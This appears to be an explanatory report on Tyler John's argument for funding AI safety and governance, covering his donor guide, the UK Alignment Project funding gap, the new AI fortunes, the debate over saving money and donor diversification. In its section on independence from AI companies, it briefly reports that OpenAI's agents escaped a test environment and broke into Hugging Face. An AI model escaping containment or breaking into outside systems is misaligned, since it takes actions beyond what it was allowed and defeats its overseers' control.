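# Tyler John's public case for more philanthropy in AI safety and governance

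## Who is Tyler John, and what case have they made to donors?

Tyler John is a philosopher turned grantmaker who advises wealthy donors and urges them to fund AI safety and AI governance. AI safety is research and other work meant to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm. AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and company policies that shape how people build and use AI. Nonprofits with little to sell do much of this work, so it depends heavily on donations.

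John has argued for caring about the future, and later for funding AI work in particular, in a 2019 forum post, a 2021 book and, most fully, *The Foundation Layer*, a guide for donors that was online by February 2026. The guide accompanies the Foundation Layer Fund, a grantmaking fund that John manages at the Effective Institutions Project (EIP), a US nonprofit. The guide's central claim is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which John describes as AI that can do everything humans can do, may be only a few years away, and that private donors are well placed to pay for the preparations.

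### How money moves in this field

The simplest gift goes straight from a donor to a grantee, the organisation or person who does the work. Large gifts often involve an intermediary. A philanthropic adviser helps the donor choose grants, often without holding the money. A fund holds money from several donors, and its manager decides where to grant it.

Longview Philanthropy, where John used to work, advises donors but leaves the decisions to them. It works with both first-time givers and people who have given large sums for decades. It introduces them to experts, invites them to briefings on the risks it studies, and shows them current grant opportunities, explaining why it likes them.

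Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who set up the foundation Good Ventures in 2011. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 overview of funders, ranks it as the biggest in the field by far, though AI safety is only one of about a dozen causes it supports. Its staff usually find grantees through their own research, so a nonprofit's funding in this field can depend heavily on one team's judgement.

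Another approach is regranting, in which a platform gives individuals small budgets to grant as they see fit. Manifund (2025) gave each of its chosen AI safety experts at least $100,000, mostly for early projects needing between $5,000 and $50,000. It had raised $2.25 million for that year's programme when it announced the first ten regrantors. Regranting is attractive because it is fast, since one person who knows the work can approve a grant without a committee.

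US tax law also divides the groups that donors can fund. Charities under section 501(c)(3) can offer donors a tax deduction, but they may do only limited lobbying and must stay out of election campaigns. Groups under section 501(c)(4) may lobby freely, but their donors get no deduction. People in the field call donations to the two kinds of group "c3 money" and "c4 money". The limits on c3 money don't affect a donor who wants to fund laboratory research, but one who wants a bill passed may have to give up the deduction.

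### From future generations to AI grants

John came to this work from political philosophy. Longview Philanthropy's staff biography *Dr Tyler John*, which was online in April 2024, lists a Rutgers University doctorate in political philosophy and institutional design, the study of how the rules of a parliament, an agency or a court change what the people inside it do. It also lists contributions to journals including *Ethics* and *Economics and Philosophy*, and fellowships with the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research and the US National Institutes of Health.

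John was interested in institutions that neglect people not yet born. In *Institutions for Future Generations*, posted in November 2019 on a forum for effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources), John (2019) proposed finding political and economic arrangements that would serve the long-term future and then working to get governments to adopt them. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill had already suggested one such idea, age-weighted voting, which would give younger people's votes more weight because they will live longer with the results.

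The two then wrote a paper together. John and MacAskill (2020), in *Longtermist institutional reform*, start from arithmetic: if humanity lasts only as long as a typical species, it still has hundreds of thousands of years ahead, and future people will probably outnumber the living by thousands or millions to one. Governments nonetheless plan for the next election. John and MacAskill blame uncertainty, bias, election incentives and time inconsistency (the habit of making a sensible long-range plan and then abandoning it when the costs fall due). They propose four reforms:

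- research institutions and archivists inside government
- posterity impact assessments, which would make lawmakers examine the long-run effects of what they pass
- futures assemblies, in which citizens deliberate on behalf of later generations
- a legislative house for future generations

This is a theory of why governments prepare badly for large, distant problems in general, not just AI. A person who believes it has a reason to look for money outside government.

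The paper became a chapter in *The Long View* (Cargill and John, 2021), a book of essays that John co-edited with Natalie Cargill, who had founded Longview and ran it. The book lists John as both Longview's head of research and a PhD candidate, although the later staff biography places the doctorate before the job. In the introduction, Cargill and John made an early public appeal to philanthropists. They defend longtermism, the view that it is particularly important to act now to safeguard future generations, and end by telling philanthropists that they have "the power, the opportunity and the moral obligation to protect posterity".

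One chapter of that book covers AI, written by Amanda Askell of the AI company Anthropic, alongside a chapter on pandemics and another on climate risk. But the book already makes an argument about money that John would later apply to AI. Cargill and John cite a group in the British Parliament that had the equivalent of one full-time staff member for a year. In that time it supported the creation of a bill on future generations, opened an inquiry and grew to 75 parliamentary members. They conclude that a little well-placed private money can influence institutions that have vastly more.

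Longview told donors its services were free. John's work there narrowed towards AI, and by April 2024 John was programme officer for emerging technology governance, leading Longview's grantmaking on how governments and companies should handle new technologies, "especially artificial intelligence". The biography doesn't list the grants, so it shows what John was responsible for but little about the results.

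John then worked independently for a time as a grantee. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models, was one of Manifund's 2025 regrantors. *Neel Nanda*, Manifund's record of Nanda's grants, lists payments of $20,000 and $30,000 to a project named "Philanthropic advising". In a short comment approving the support for John, Manifund said that the work at Longview justified funding some experimentation and that it was reasonable to keep some of the plans private. Manifund also expressed enthusiasm for one idea, a large prize for biosecurity. Public information shows what the money was for but little about what came of it.

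By February 2026 John had joined EIP, where John is Senior AI Program Officer. *Effective Institutions Project*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that tracks advocacy groups and their funders, names Ian David Moss as EIP's founder and as its executive director since 2021. EIP began as a working group on how institutions make decisions. Its early funding included $95,000 from an effective altruism fund in 2021 and $300,000 over eighteen months from the David and Lucile Packard Foundation in 2022. Longview was among its partners.

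EIP was already advising donors about AI before John arrived, and had published a funder's guide to AI governance in September 2023. Founders Pledge's *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance* describes a workshop whose participants planned to give hundreds of millions of dollars for AI research and advocacy in 2024, and a six-session course for donors curious about AI. Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give money away, believed EIP was the only organisation trying to reach large mainstream donors while also connecting the separate camps of AI funders. Founders Pledge was recommending EIP for donations when it made this judgement, but the judgement explains why someone with John's history would fit there.

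### The guide and its readers

*The Foundation Layer* carries the subtitle "A philanthropic strategy for the AGI transition". It grew out of five years in which John advised dozens of philanthropists, and it has the shape of a long conversation with one of them. Longterm Wiki's *The Foundation Layer* entry, which reproduces the guide's opening page, classes it as a work for major donors and not for researchers. The main text has seven chapters:

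1. Introduction
2. The Exponential Trend
3. Civilization-scale Threats
4. The Philanthropic Solution
5. The Case for Philanthropy
6. Political Giving and Impact Investing
7. Why the Problem Remains Neglected — For Now

Three appendices follow, on how to get started, AI consciousness and how AI works. John spends the early chapters on whether there is a problem at all and leaves the technical explanation until the end, after the practical advice. This order suggests that he is writing for people who made their fortunes in other businesses and have heard both alarming and dismissive things about AI, rather than for machine learning researchers, who would need little of this material.

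The sixth chapter goes beyond ordinary charity to political giving (money for campaigns, parties or lobbying) and impact investing (buying a stake in a company for the good it may do as well as for the return). The Foundation Layer Fund can do little political giving because it takes 501(c)(3) money. Effective Institutions Project's *The Foundation Layer Fund* lists John's five areas for grants, from alignment science (making AI reliably follow instructions) to talent and infrastructure. The page also invites major donors to write to John at an address on the guide's web domain. John both wrote the guide and manages the fund, so readers who are persuaded by the guide and ask him what to do next are asking someone with a fund to raise money for.

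The fund is legally a project of Effective Institutions Project (EIP), which is itself a project hosted by a foundation called Nine Muses. EIP lists the fund beside an appeal for its own running costs. Small nonprofits often use a host in this way to take tax-deductible gifts without setting up their own charity. The fund's page refers to the guide's chapters on solutions and philanthropy as III and IV, but the guide numbers them IV and V, so readers can find them more reliably by title.

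The guide's opening page carries an endorsement from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work behind modern AI. Hinton calls the guide "extremely useful" for any philanthropist interested in funding AI safety and preparedness, but this does not commit him to John's estimates or choice of grants. In January, Goldberg (2026) reported for the University of Toronto that Good Ventures had made a gift to support Hinton's own public work on AI safety. Hinton said there that philanthropy is "very important for AI safety right now", but also that it is a problem that philanthropists are funding most of it.

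### The argument in outline

On the guide's opening page John compresses the whole case into a few paragraphs. Set out as steps, it runs like this.

1. **AGI may arrive soon.** John writes of a "meaningful chance" of AI that can do everything humans can do "in just a few years". This is a claim about probability, and a donor can accept it while thinking a later date more likely. What it has to establish is that the chance is too large to ignore.

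2. **AGI would bring three threats to civilisation.** People could lose control of AI systems, so that the systems act against human wishes and nobody can correct them. AI could help develop dangerous dual-use technology, meaning technology with both peaceful and harmful applications; John's example is novel bioweapons. And AI could concentrate power radically, leaving a small group able to dominate everyone else. Loss of control needs no villain, whereas a bioweapon attack does. In the case of concentrated power the AI might work exactly as its owners intend.

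3. **Most of these problems have clear remedies.** John names machine learning research, defensive technologies and governance approaches, and calls the solutions "mostly clear, tractable". The point matters a good deal to a donor, because a danger that money cannot reduce is no reason to give.

4. **There is little time to put the remedies in place.** With an ordinary technology, John argues, society can adapt by trial and error over decades. AI is improving and spreading faster than any technology before it, increasingly helps to design itself, and arrives under weak institutions with little technical expertise. John adds that the seven companies behind it "account for 24% of global GDP". That figure makes sense only as a comparison between the companies' stock market value and the world's yearly output, since seven firms do not produce a quarter of everything.

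5. **Philanthropy can supply what is missing.** John's precedent is the Cold War, when, on this telling, philanthropists were the glue that held the world together. The claim about the present is bolder: philanthropists have already done as much for AGI safety and preparedness as governments and AI companies, with a tiny fraction of their resources. The problem has now outgrown the existing donors, and John calls for "everyone", with more money, more approaches and more talent.

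The argument has changed since 2021. Cargill and John based their book's appeal on the enormous number of people who might live in the far future, so a reader who felt no duty to those people could dismiss it. The five steps don't need that premise. If AGI could arrive within years, the people at risk include the donor and the donor's children, and ordinary concern for them is enough. This makes the newer case easier to present to someone unfamiliar with moral philosophy, but also much more dependent on when AGI arrives.

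A donor could accept that AGI is close and dangerous and still decide not to give. The remedies may be less clear than John believes, there may be too little time left to turn money into useful work, or somebody else may pay. John devotes a chapter to that last possibility, and its title hedges by saying that the problem remains neglected "for now".

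## Is AI safety short of money, and does it need the money now?

John claims that AI safety has a funding gap, meaning that worthwhile work is not happening for lack of money. He also claims that donors have only a few years to close the gap, because AGI may arrive before the work is done. A donor could accept either claim without the other. Someone who thinks the gap is real but AGI is decades away can wait for better projects. Even a donor who expects AGI soon has no need to hurry if somebody else is about to pay for everything useful.

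### How big is the gap?

The most concrete evidence in *The Foundation Layer* is the Alignment Project, a grant round for alignment research run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. By John's account, 832 applicants asked for $320 million. The institute judged about $50 million of the proposed work valuable and had $10 million to spend.

Applicants asked for $310 million more than was available, but funding all the work that the institute thought valuable would have taken only $40 million more. The other $270 million was for proposals that the institute did not rate highly enough. A more generous offer would probably have attracted more of these proposals, and advertising alone could increase the $310 million gap. The $40 million is therefore the better figure for donors to use, though it is an upper limit, because some of the applicants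 who missed out will have found money elsewhere.

The UK AI Security Institute's count of applications matches John's. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60. The announcement doesn't give totals for the money requested or for the work judged valuable, so the $320 million and $50 million figures rest on John's account. His $10 million figure is harder to reconcile with the public record, because the project launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million, or about $20 million. John may have been counting only part of the support, some of which comes as computing time.

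By February 2026, new partners had added £12 million to the budget, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, bringing it to £27 million, or roughly $36 million. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* confirms that the round awarded slightly more than that. A budget of $36 million leaves about $14 million of John's $50 million of valuable work unfunded, around a third of the original gap.

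Forty-one shortlisted applicants got nothing. The average grant was about £450,000, so funding all of them would have cost about £18 million ($25 million). As a rough estimate of the shortfall in this round, that is probably too high, because expert reviewers had reasons to prefer the 60 that were funded. Either way, one very rich person could have covered the shortfall.

Doing the same again would have been harder. In its February release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government promised a second round that summer. The institute has since called a similar programme "unlikely" in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason, and the obstacle could as easily be staff time as money. A donor who reads about a gap in an old round would need to find out whether anyone can still spend the money.

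### Have philanthropists done as much as governments and companies?

John claims that philanthropists have matched governments and AI companies in results. Comparing budgets can't settle this, and there is no agreed way to compare the results of a training programme with those of a government laboratory. The claim is most plausible for the years when few governments had anyone working on AI safety. Coefficient Giving cites ten years of its own grantmaking as evidence that well-aimed philanthropy can reduce the worst risks, although it made that argument while inviting other donors to join it.

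The claim fits the present less well, as John's own example, the Alignment Project, shows. A government set up the project and runs it. Its backers include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, four AI and cloud companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services) and several philanthropies, among them Schmidt Sciences. Philanthropists still matter here, but they are one partner among several. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* called the initial money a meaningful addition to the field. The institute has also recruited more than 100 technical staff and has priority access to leading AI models, which a private foundation would struggle to buy at any price.

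John's line about seven companies and 24% of global GDP seems to compare the companies' market value with one year's production. Global GDP is a little over $110 trillion a year, and 24% of that is about $27 trillion, close to the output of the entire United States. The companies' shares could plausibly be worth about that much, but share prices reflect all the profits that investors expect in future years, so the comparison is like one between the price of a house and a year's rent. The line does show that the companies are enormous, but not how much safety work lacks funding.

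### The new AI fortunes

The bigger change since John wrote the guide is in the supply of money. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (May 2026) added up the charitable money tied to OpenAI and Anthropic, using valuations of $850 billion and $900 billion respectively.

| Source | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI | about $220 billion |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | 80% of a stake of about 13% | about $90 billion |
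| Anthropic's employees | an older estimate of $20–40 billion, raised because the company's value has grown | about $60 billion |

The figure for the co-founders is based on their pledge to give away 80% of their wealth. The figure for employees reflects a company scheme that matches staff donations. The total excludes Anthropic's planned Public Benefit Fund.

Together the three pools come to about $370 billion. Ransohoff assumes their owners will want to spend 10% a year, or $37 billion. If the companies double in value and the donors aim for 15%, the figure is around $100 billion. Americans give about $600 billion a year to charity in total. Coefficient Giving spends about $1 billion a year across all its causes, so even the low estimate is dozens of times its budget.

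But this is an estimate of what donors may intend to spend. Before the money becomes a grant, someone has to sell the shares at a price that holds up, and the owner has to honour the pledge and choose AI safety over medicine, poverty or any other cause. Ransohoff acknowledges that the companies could do badly and that donors could be more cautious than expected. Others doubt the 10%. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* notes that in two earlier waves of new wealth, the rich gave away only about 1% or 1.5% a year, despite public campaigns urging them to give more. At 1.5%, $370 billion would yield less than $6 billion a year. That comparison is a bit harsh, since the historical rate covers all of a rich person's wealth and Ransohoff counts only the part already promised to charity.

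Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, also doubts Ransohoff's numbers but still expects a lot of new money. The doubt is based on the record of the Giving Pledge, an earlier promise by billionaires to donate most of their fortunes. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) is more dismissive, and treats the excitement as the latest in a series of similar predictions going back fifteen years.

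The OpenAI Foundation best shows the difference between wealth and grants, because it has begun to spend. In March 2026 it set a goal of investing at least $1 billion over the following year, which is less than half of 1% of its stake. That money is spread across several programmes, including life sciences and help for civil society. The foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* mentions a further ambition of $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", its term for helping society cope with AI's risks, but gives no date more specific than "the years ahead". The Japanese version of that essay, Zaremba's *AI 時代のレジリエンス*, puts the resilience grants then close to completion at more than $130 million.

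The huge totals therefore overstate what AI safety can expect soon, but the actual grants are already large by the field's standards. Even if only a third of that $130 million went to work John would count as safety, it would exceed the $40 million gap in the UK round. A separate problem is whether a group that scrutinises AI companies should depend on money from them, which is one reason John wants more kinds of donors.

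### Is money the thing in short supply?

John emphasises the lack of money for good AI safety projects. Ransohoff expects the opposite problem, too few good projects for the money available, and thinks philanthropy is orders of magnitude short of the strong organisations it would need. The forum post *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* discusses the same concern, which Hughes-Smith calls "the absorption problem".

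The UK round supports both views. Good proposals went without funding, as John says. But if the institute judged $50 million of the $320 million requested to be for valuable work, then 84% of the requested money was for weaker proposals. The institute could have funded good research with another $40 million, but most of another $300 million would have gone to those weaker proposals.

Money can increase the supply of good projects, though. The 60 winners include economists from Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour, and a Stanford team working on more predictable ways to train AI. Grants can bring established researchers into the field as well as pay the ones already there. But money can't easily produce an experienced research director or a trusted organisation in a few months.

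In October 2025, before most of the new fortunes were apparent, Coefficient Giving thought the field had too little money overall. It said it could typically offer outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Part of that advantage came from groups that Good Ventures was badly placed to support, so it wouldn't disappear just because the field's total funding rose. The multiple is Coefficient Giving's own estimate, and it was recruiting donors at the time.

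For a new donor, the useful question is what a particular group would do with the next $100,000. Money is the constraint if the group would hire someone it has already interviewed, but more money may go unspent if the group has been searching for a year without finding the person it needs.

### The case for hurrying

John argues that funding is urgent because AI leaves society too little time for trial and error. Grants also take time to produce anything. The Alignment Project, for example, opened in July 2025 and announced its winners in February 2026, so the new research had to wait seven months to start. A law takes longer, because someone has to draft it, legislators have to pass it and an agency has to hire the people to enforce it.

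Some prominent forecasts have since moved closer to John's. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the shortest forecast among them gave only even odds that such AI would arrive before 2029. They now put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, which is limited support for such a large revision. A donor who doubts the central forecast might still think a one-in-three chance justifies some preparation.

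Even when giving quickly, a donor who believes the forecast of short timelines should prefer groups that can use the money within weeks, and be wary of five-year research plans. If a donor started a programme as slow as the UK's in December 2026, the winners would find out in about July 2027, possibly just as AI was beginning to take over their work.

### The case for waiting

William MacAskill, John's former co-author, takes an opposing view. He discusses it with Tom Davidson, his colleague at the research organisation Forethought, in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, an informal conversation about early-stage research. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does the research that improves AI, so that each advance speeds up the next. MacAskill and Davidson argue that donors should do most of their spending during that period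 and not treat the arrival of AGI as a deadline.

They have two main reasons. First, they think markets have not priced in what is coming, so investments could plausibly grow tenfold to a hundredfold. Second, each dollar could buy more later. Once AI can do the work of skilled staff, an organisation no longer has to spend years hiring, and a donor could pay for huge amounts of AI research on defences against biological attack, information security or the inner workings of AI systems.

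Suppose a donor has $1 million and expects investments to grow tenfold. The choice is between $1 million of grants now and $10 million later, so a dollar given now has to do more than ten times the good of a dollar given later. There is also some chance that the later grants never happen, because the investment fails, the donor loses interest or a catastrophe comes first. The rule becomes:

good per dollar now > chance of giving later × growth × good per dollar later

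With a 50% chance, a dollar given today has to do more than five times as much good as a dollar given later if the money would grow tenfold, and more than fifty times as much if it would grow a hundredfold. MacAskill and Davidson take seriously the risk that donors will change their minds, and suggest that a donor could irrevocably hand the money to an independent foundation with a binding constitution.

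Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer quoted in the forum discussion of *Contra MacAskill*, thinks the case for waiting is badly wrong. He expects later money to do far less good because either humanity will already have lost, or things will be going well and funding will be abundant. Investing in AI may also bring the danger sooner. A 20% chance of disaster doesn't defeat the case for waiting by itself, since it only lowers the bar from ten to eight. The risk matters much more if early grants can reduce it, because no later gift can undo an extinction. One commenter traces the disagreement to this point. MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in how good they are, so improving them may matter more than making survival more likely, and there may be better chances to improve them later.

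Carol N answered MacAskill in August 2026 in Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. According to that piece, MacAskill suggested in a draft of his argument that a large donor might give 5% of a philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund would raise that to 30–50%, mainly because other donors' money will grow too, since the people likely to fund this work already hold shares in AI companies. A donor's $1 billion might be half of this year's funding, but after growing to $10 billion it could be 1% of a trillion dollars a year. The donor would then have less influence, if influence depends on their share of all the money.

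That trillion is ten times Ransohoff's high figure of $100 billion a year, so it assumes the donors follow through. If they gave only 1.5% of the $370 billion each year, tenfold growth would bring that to about $56 billion, and the patient donor's $10 billion would make up 15% of the combined money, still well below half. But if only a tenth of the $56 billion went to the same field, the patient donor's share would be almost two-thirds, and waiting would have increased it. Manifund's reply therefore depends on how much of the new wealth reaches AI safety, which nobody knows yet.

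The argument from lead times is stronger. Organisations need time to work out what to do and to earn trust, and donors need practice before they can give away large sums well. Elections happen on fixed dates, and money that comes after AGI arrives will be too late to help pass a law that has to be in force before then. Carol N also objects to handing hundreds of billions of dollars to a more capable AI and asking it to solve alignment, which looks a lot like letting AI take over.

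MacAskill accepts much of this, and says that spending now to help donors give more and better at the crucial time will often look like the best option. Carol N points out that ordinary grants to young organisations do much the same thing. MacAskill also worries that the whole argument could fail if good philanthropy depends on learning from the real world one step at a time, which extra AI labour can't speed up.

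Shorter timelines don't settle whether AI safety needs the money now. In November 2026 Davidson argued in Forethought's newsletter that the evidence for shorter timelines also makes an intelligence explosion more likely. That strengthens John's warning about how little time is left, but it also makes the large investment returns more believable.

The size of the donor matters more. MacAskill and Davidson both consider the case for waiting much weaker for small donors, and MacAskill thinks there are already good opportunities to spend perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A donor with $20 billion would quickly run through the best current projects and have to fund worse ones, but a donor with $5 million would not, and could have paid for about eight more average-sized projects in the UK round.

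## Why does John want many kinds of donors instead of a few large ones?

In *The Foundation Layer*, John calls for "all hands on deck", even though the new AI fortunes could in theory pay for every safety project now looking for money. He asks for donors who would normally have little to do with each other: Republicans and Democrats, Europeans and Chinese, cautious and risk-taking givers, and supporters and opponents of the tech industry.

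That list suggests three reasons for donor diversification, or spreading a field's or an organisation's income over more donors and more kinds of donor. People with different views will fund different work. Some groups need backers whom politicians on their own side trust. A group that scrutinises AI companies needs money from outside those companies. Others in the field add that a group with one big funder may have to close if that funder leaves.

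### How concentrated is the money?

The November 2026 edition of the *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates what each of thirteen funders gives to AI safety.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
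| Astralis Foundation, British and Swedish | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | $566 million | about $1.85 billion |

On these numbers, Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% to 54% in a year. The figures are rough because some money appears twice when one funder gives to another. Coefficient's $1 billion is also probably too high for AI safety alone, since it covers catastrophic risks in general. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Coefficient expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities. That leaves roughly $1 billion for everything else, including farm animals. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is uncertain because the foundation had not published a list of its AI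 resilience grants by November.

Funders in different rows can also get their money from the same person. Besides funding Coefficient, Moskovitz provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided the other $34 million. Both are also backing Lightcone Commons, one of the seven smaller funders. A nonprofit with grants from all three funders could get most of its income from two households.

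### Losing a funder, and disagreeing with one

Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues that a better test of concentration than counting funders is whether anyone else could take over if a group's main funder withdrew. He thinks nobody could for many of Coefficient's grantees. Lewars runs an advisory firm for donors, which he discloses as a conflict of interest. But he reports being in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan, so dependence can affect a group's decisions even while it is still funded.

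The field has lost a large funder before. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* recounts how fraud at FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, hurt nonprofits that had counted on grants from its charitable arm. The closure of a smaller funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, went better in August 2026. It had about $3.7 million left and set aside $2.8 million for existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, which also took over its live applications. But the Long-Term Future Fund had given only $1.2 million in 2025, whereas the other twelve funders would have to more than double their spending to replace Coefficient.

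A funder that stays in the field can still make mistakes. Coefficient Giving admits in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it was slow to act on its view that better AI was making technical safety research more worthwhile. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a small multi-donor fund, was already paying for some of that work.

Suppose each funder wrongly rejects 40% of good projects. With only one funder, those projects get nothing. With three funders who judge independently, a good project gets nothing only if all three reject it, which happens to 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%, of good projects. If the three hire from the same circle and read the same advice, they will make the same mistakes and the figure will stay close to 40%. This is a good argument for John's emphasis on *kinds* of donors, since three more funders like Coefficient would add money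 but might not fund many of the good projects it wrongly rejects.

Some of the existing funders have different priorities. Tallinn's include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI. Macroscopic is interested in the welfare of AI systems and in how advanced systems might cooperate with each other. Astralis funds safety work in Asia, including China. Lewars adds that funders suit different sizes of grant, because a team set up to investigate a $100 million proposal is usually too slow for a $100,000 one.

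### Political credibility

A donor's identity matters more in politics than in laboratory research. Coefficient Giving says that right-of-centre groups do better with funders who are recognisably right-of-centre, and groups working on European policy do better with funders who are recognisably European. It also said in October 2025 that some conservative groups might do useful work on AI policy but be a poor fit for Good Ventures.

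The problem has become more pressing since then. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes several attacks by US officials that September. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to strong-arm the military. Coefficient's founders and many of its early staff were sympathetic to effective altruism, so a Washington group that depends on its grants is easy to attack, however good its research is. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, conceded that the label has "a lot of baggage" in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

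The attacks don't seem to have made the public less worried. Nolan and Forlini cite a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. A conservative group with conservative money that wants to talk about the same risk therefore has an audience.

European money is easier to find. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years. John's hope for Chinese donors seems further from being met, because the *AI safety funder bulletin* profiles no Chinese funders.

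### Independence from the companies

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and studies whether their developers could lose control of them. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its published rule doesn't mention the OpenAI Foundation, but the foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so METR could hardly accept its grants while refusing small donations from OpenAI's engineers. METR therefore can't rely on the second-largest funder in the table or on wealthy Anthropic employees.

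METR used to be less strict. An earlier fundraising post in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* said it was open to gifts from laboratory employees, provided that they weren't senior decision-makers and that such gifts stayed below half of its funding. The same post explains that the money is hard to refuse because METR needs researchers who could work at the laboratories, and the laboratories keep raising what they pay. As the laboratories grow richer, METR needs more money but can accept it from a smaller share of wealthy people.

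METR relies on many other supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the UK AI Security Institute and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. Another supporter, Astralis, also refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. METR's *Why donate?* says this range of donors keeps its evaluations independent.

Refusing donations doesn't remove every tie to AI companies. They give METR free use of their models, which it needs for its evaluations. METR's page *Holden Karnofsky* discloses that Karnofsky, a former unpaid adviser who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president and through that marriage has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Coefficient has tried to limit its own conflicts of interest. When it and Good Ventures invest in an AI company, they give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that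 they don't profit if a policy they fund helps the company.

TNW raises a separate worry about timing. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, which had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient. If grants like that come to depend on shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, a fall in AI stocks would cut the budget for checking AI companies just when investors' doubts made checking more useful. This is mostly a future risk, because Coefficient's money currently comes mainly from a Facebook fortune. But Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to handle much of the new giving. If it does, groups with rules like METR's may also have to ask where Coefficient's money came from.

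### The implicit match

Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want less than half of their income to come from any single source. For each dollar such a group receives from someone else, it can therefore accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. Coefficient calls this an implicit match.

The size of the match depends on the limit. If a group caps its largest funder at a share *s* of its budget, and gets *E* from everybody else, the most it can take from that funder is:

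*E* × *s* / (1 − *s*)

If a funder's share of a budget is capped at *s*, each dollar from other donors allows that funder to give another *s*/(1 − *s*) dollars. That is $1 at a cap of 50%, 67 cents at 40%, and 33 cents at 25%.

If a group has a 40% cap on Good Ventures' share of its budget and $600,000 from other donors, it can accept $400,000 from Good Ventures, for a budget of $1 million. If a new donor then gives $300,000, the group can accept another $200,000 from Good Ventures, and its budget can reach $1.5 million.

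The room makes no difference if Good Ventures was giving only $250,000 anyway, since the cap wasn't limiting its grant, or if Good Ventures thinks the group is already big enough. A donor can find out by asking the group whether it has turned down money because of its cap, and asking Coefficient whether it would give more.

Even when a match is real, Good Ventures would probably have spent its dollar on something else, so the match adds only the extra good that dollar does at this group. Suppose the match is one to one, and a dollar does 2 units of good at this group and 1 at Good Ventures' next-best option. The outside donor's dollar does 2 units of good and moving the Good Ventures dollar adds 1, for a total of 3. Counting the matched dollar in full would overstate the total as 4.

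A successful match leaves the group just as dependent on Good Ventures as before. In the example, Good Ventures supplied 40% of the smaller budget and supplies 40% of the larger one. A donor who wants to reduce that dependence would want Good Ventures to give less than the full match.

### What can go wrong with more donors

Two funders can each write a large cheque to the same group without knowing about the other. Lewars says this happens, and that avoiding it takes time. Shared records should help. Manifund's Trace database, launched in August 2026, covers more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders.

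New foundations will also make worse grants than experienced ones at first, and they may hire staff away from Coefficient. Lewars accepts the worse grants as a short-term drawback. To avoid taking Coefficient's staff, he suggests recruiting elsewhere, for example among the roughly 260,000 aid professionals who recently lost their jobs. Some of them know a great deal about running grants, though few will know much about AI. Giving more to medium-sized funds that already have staff would be cheaper.

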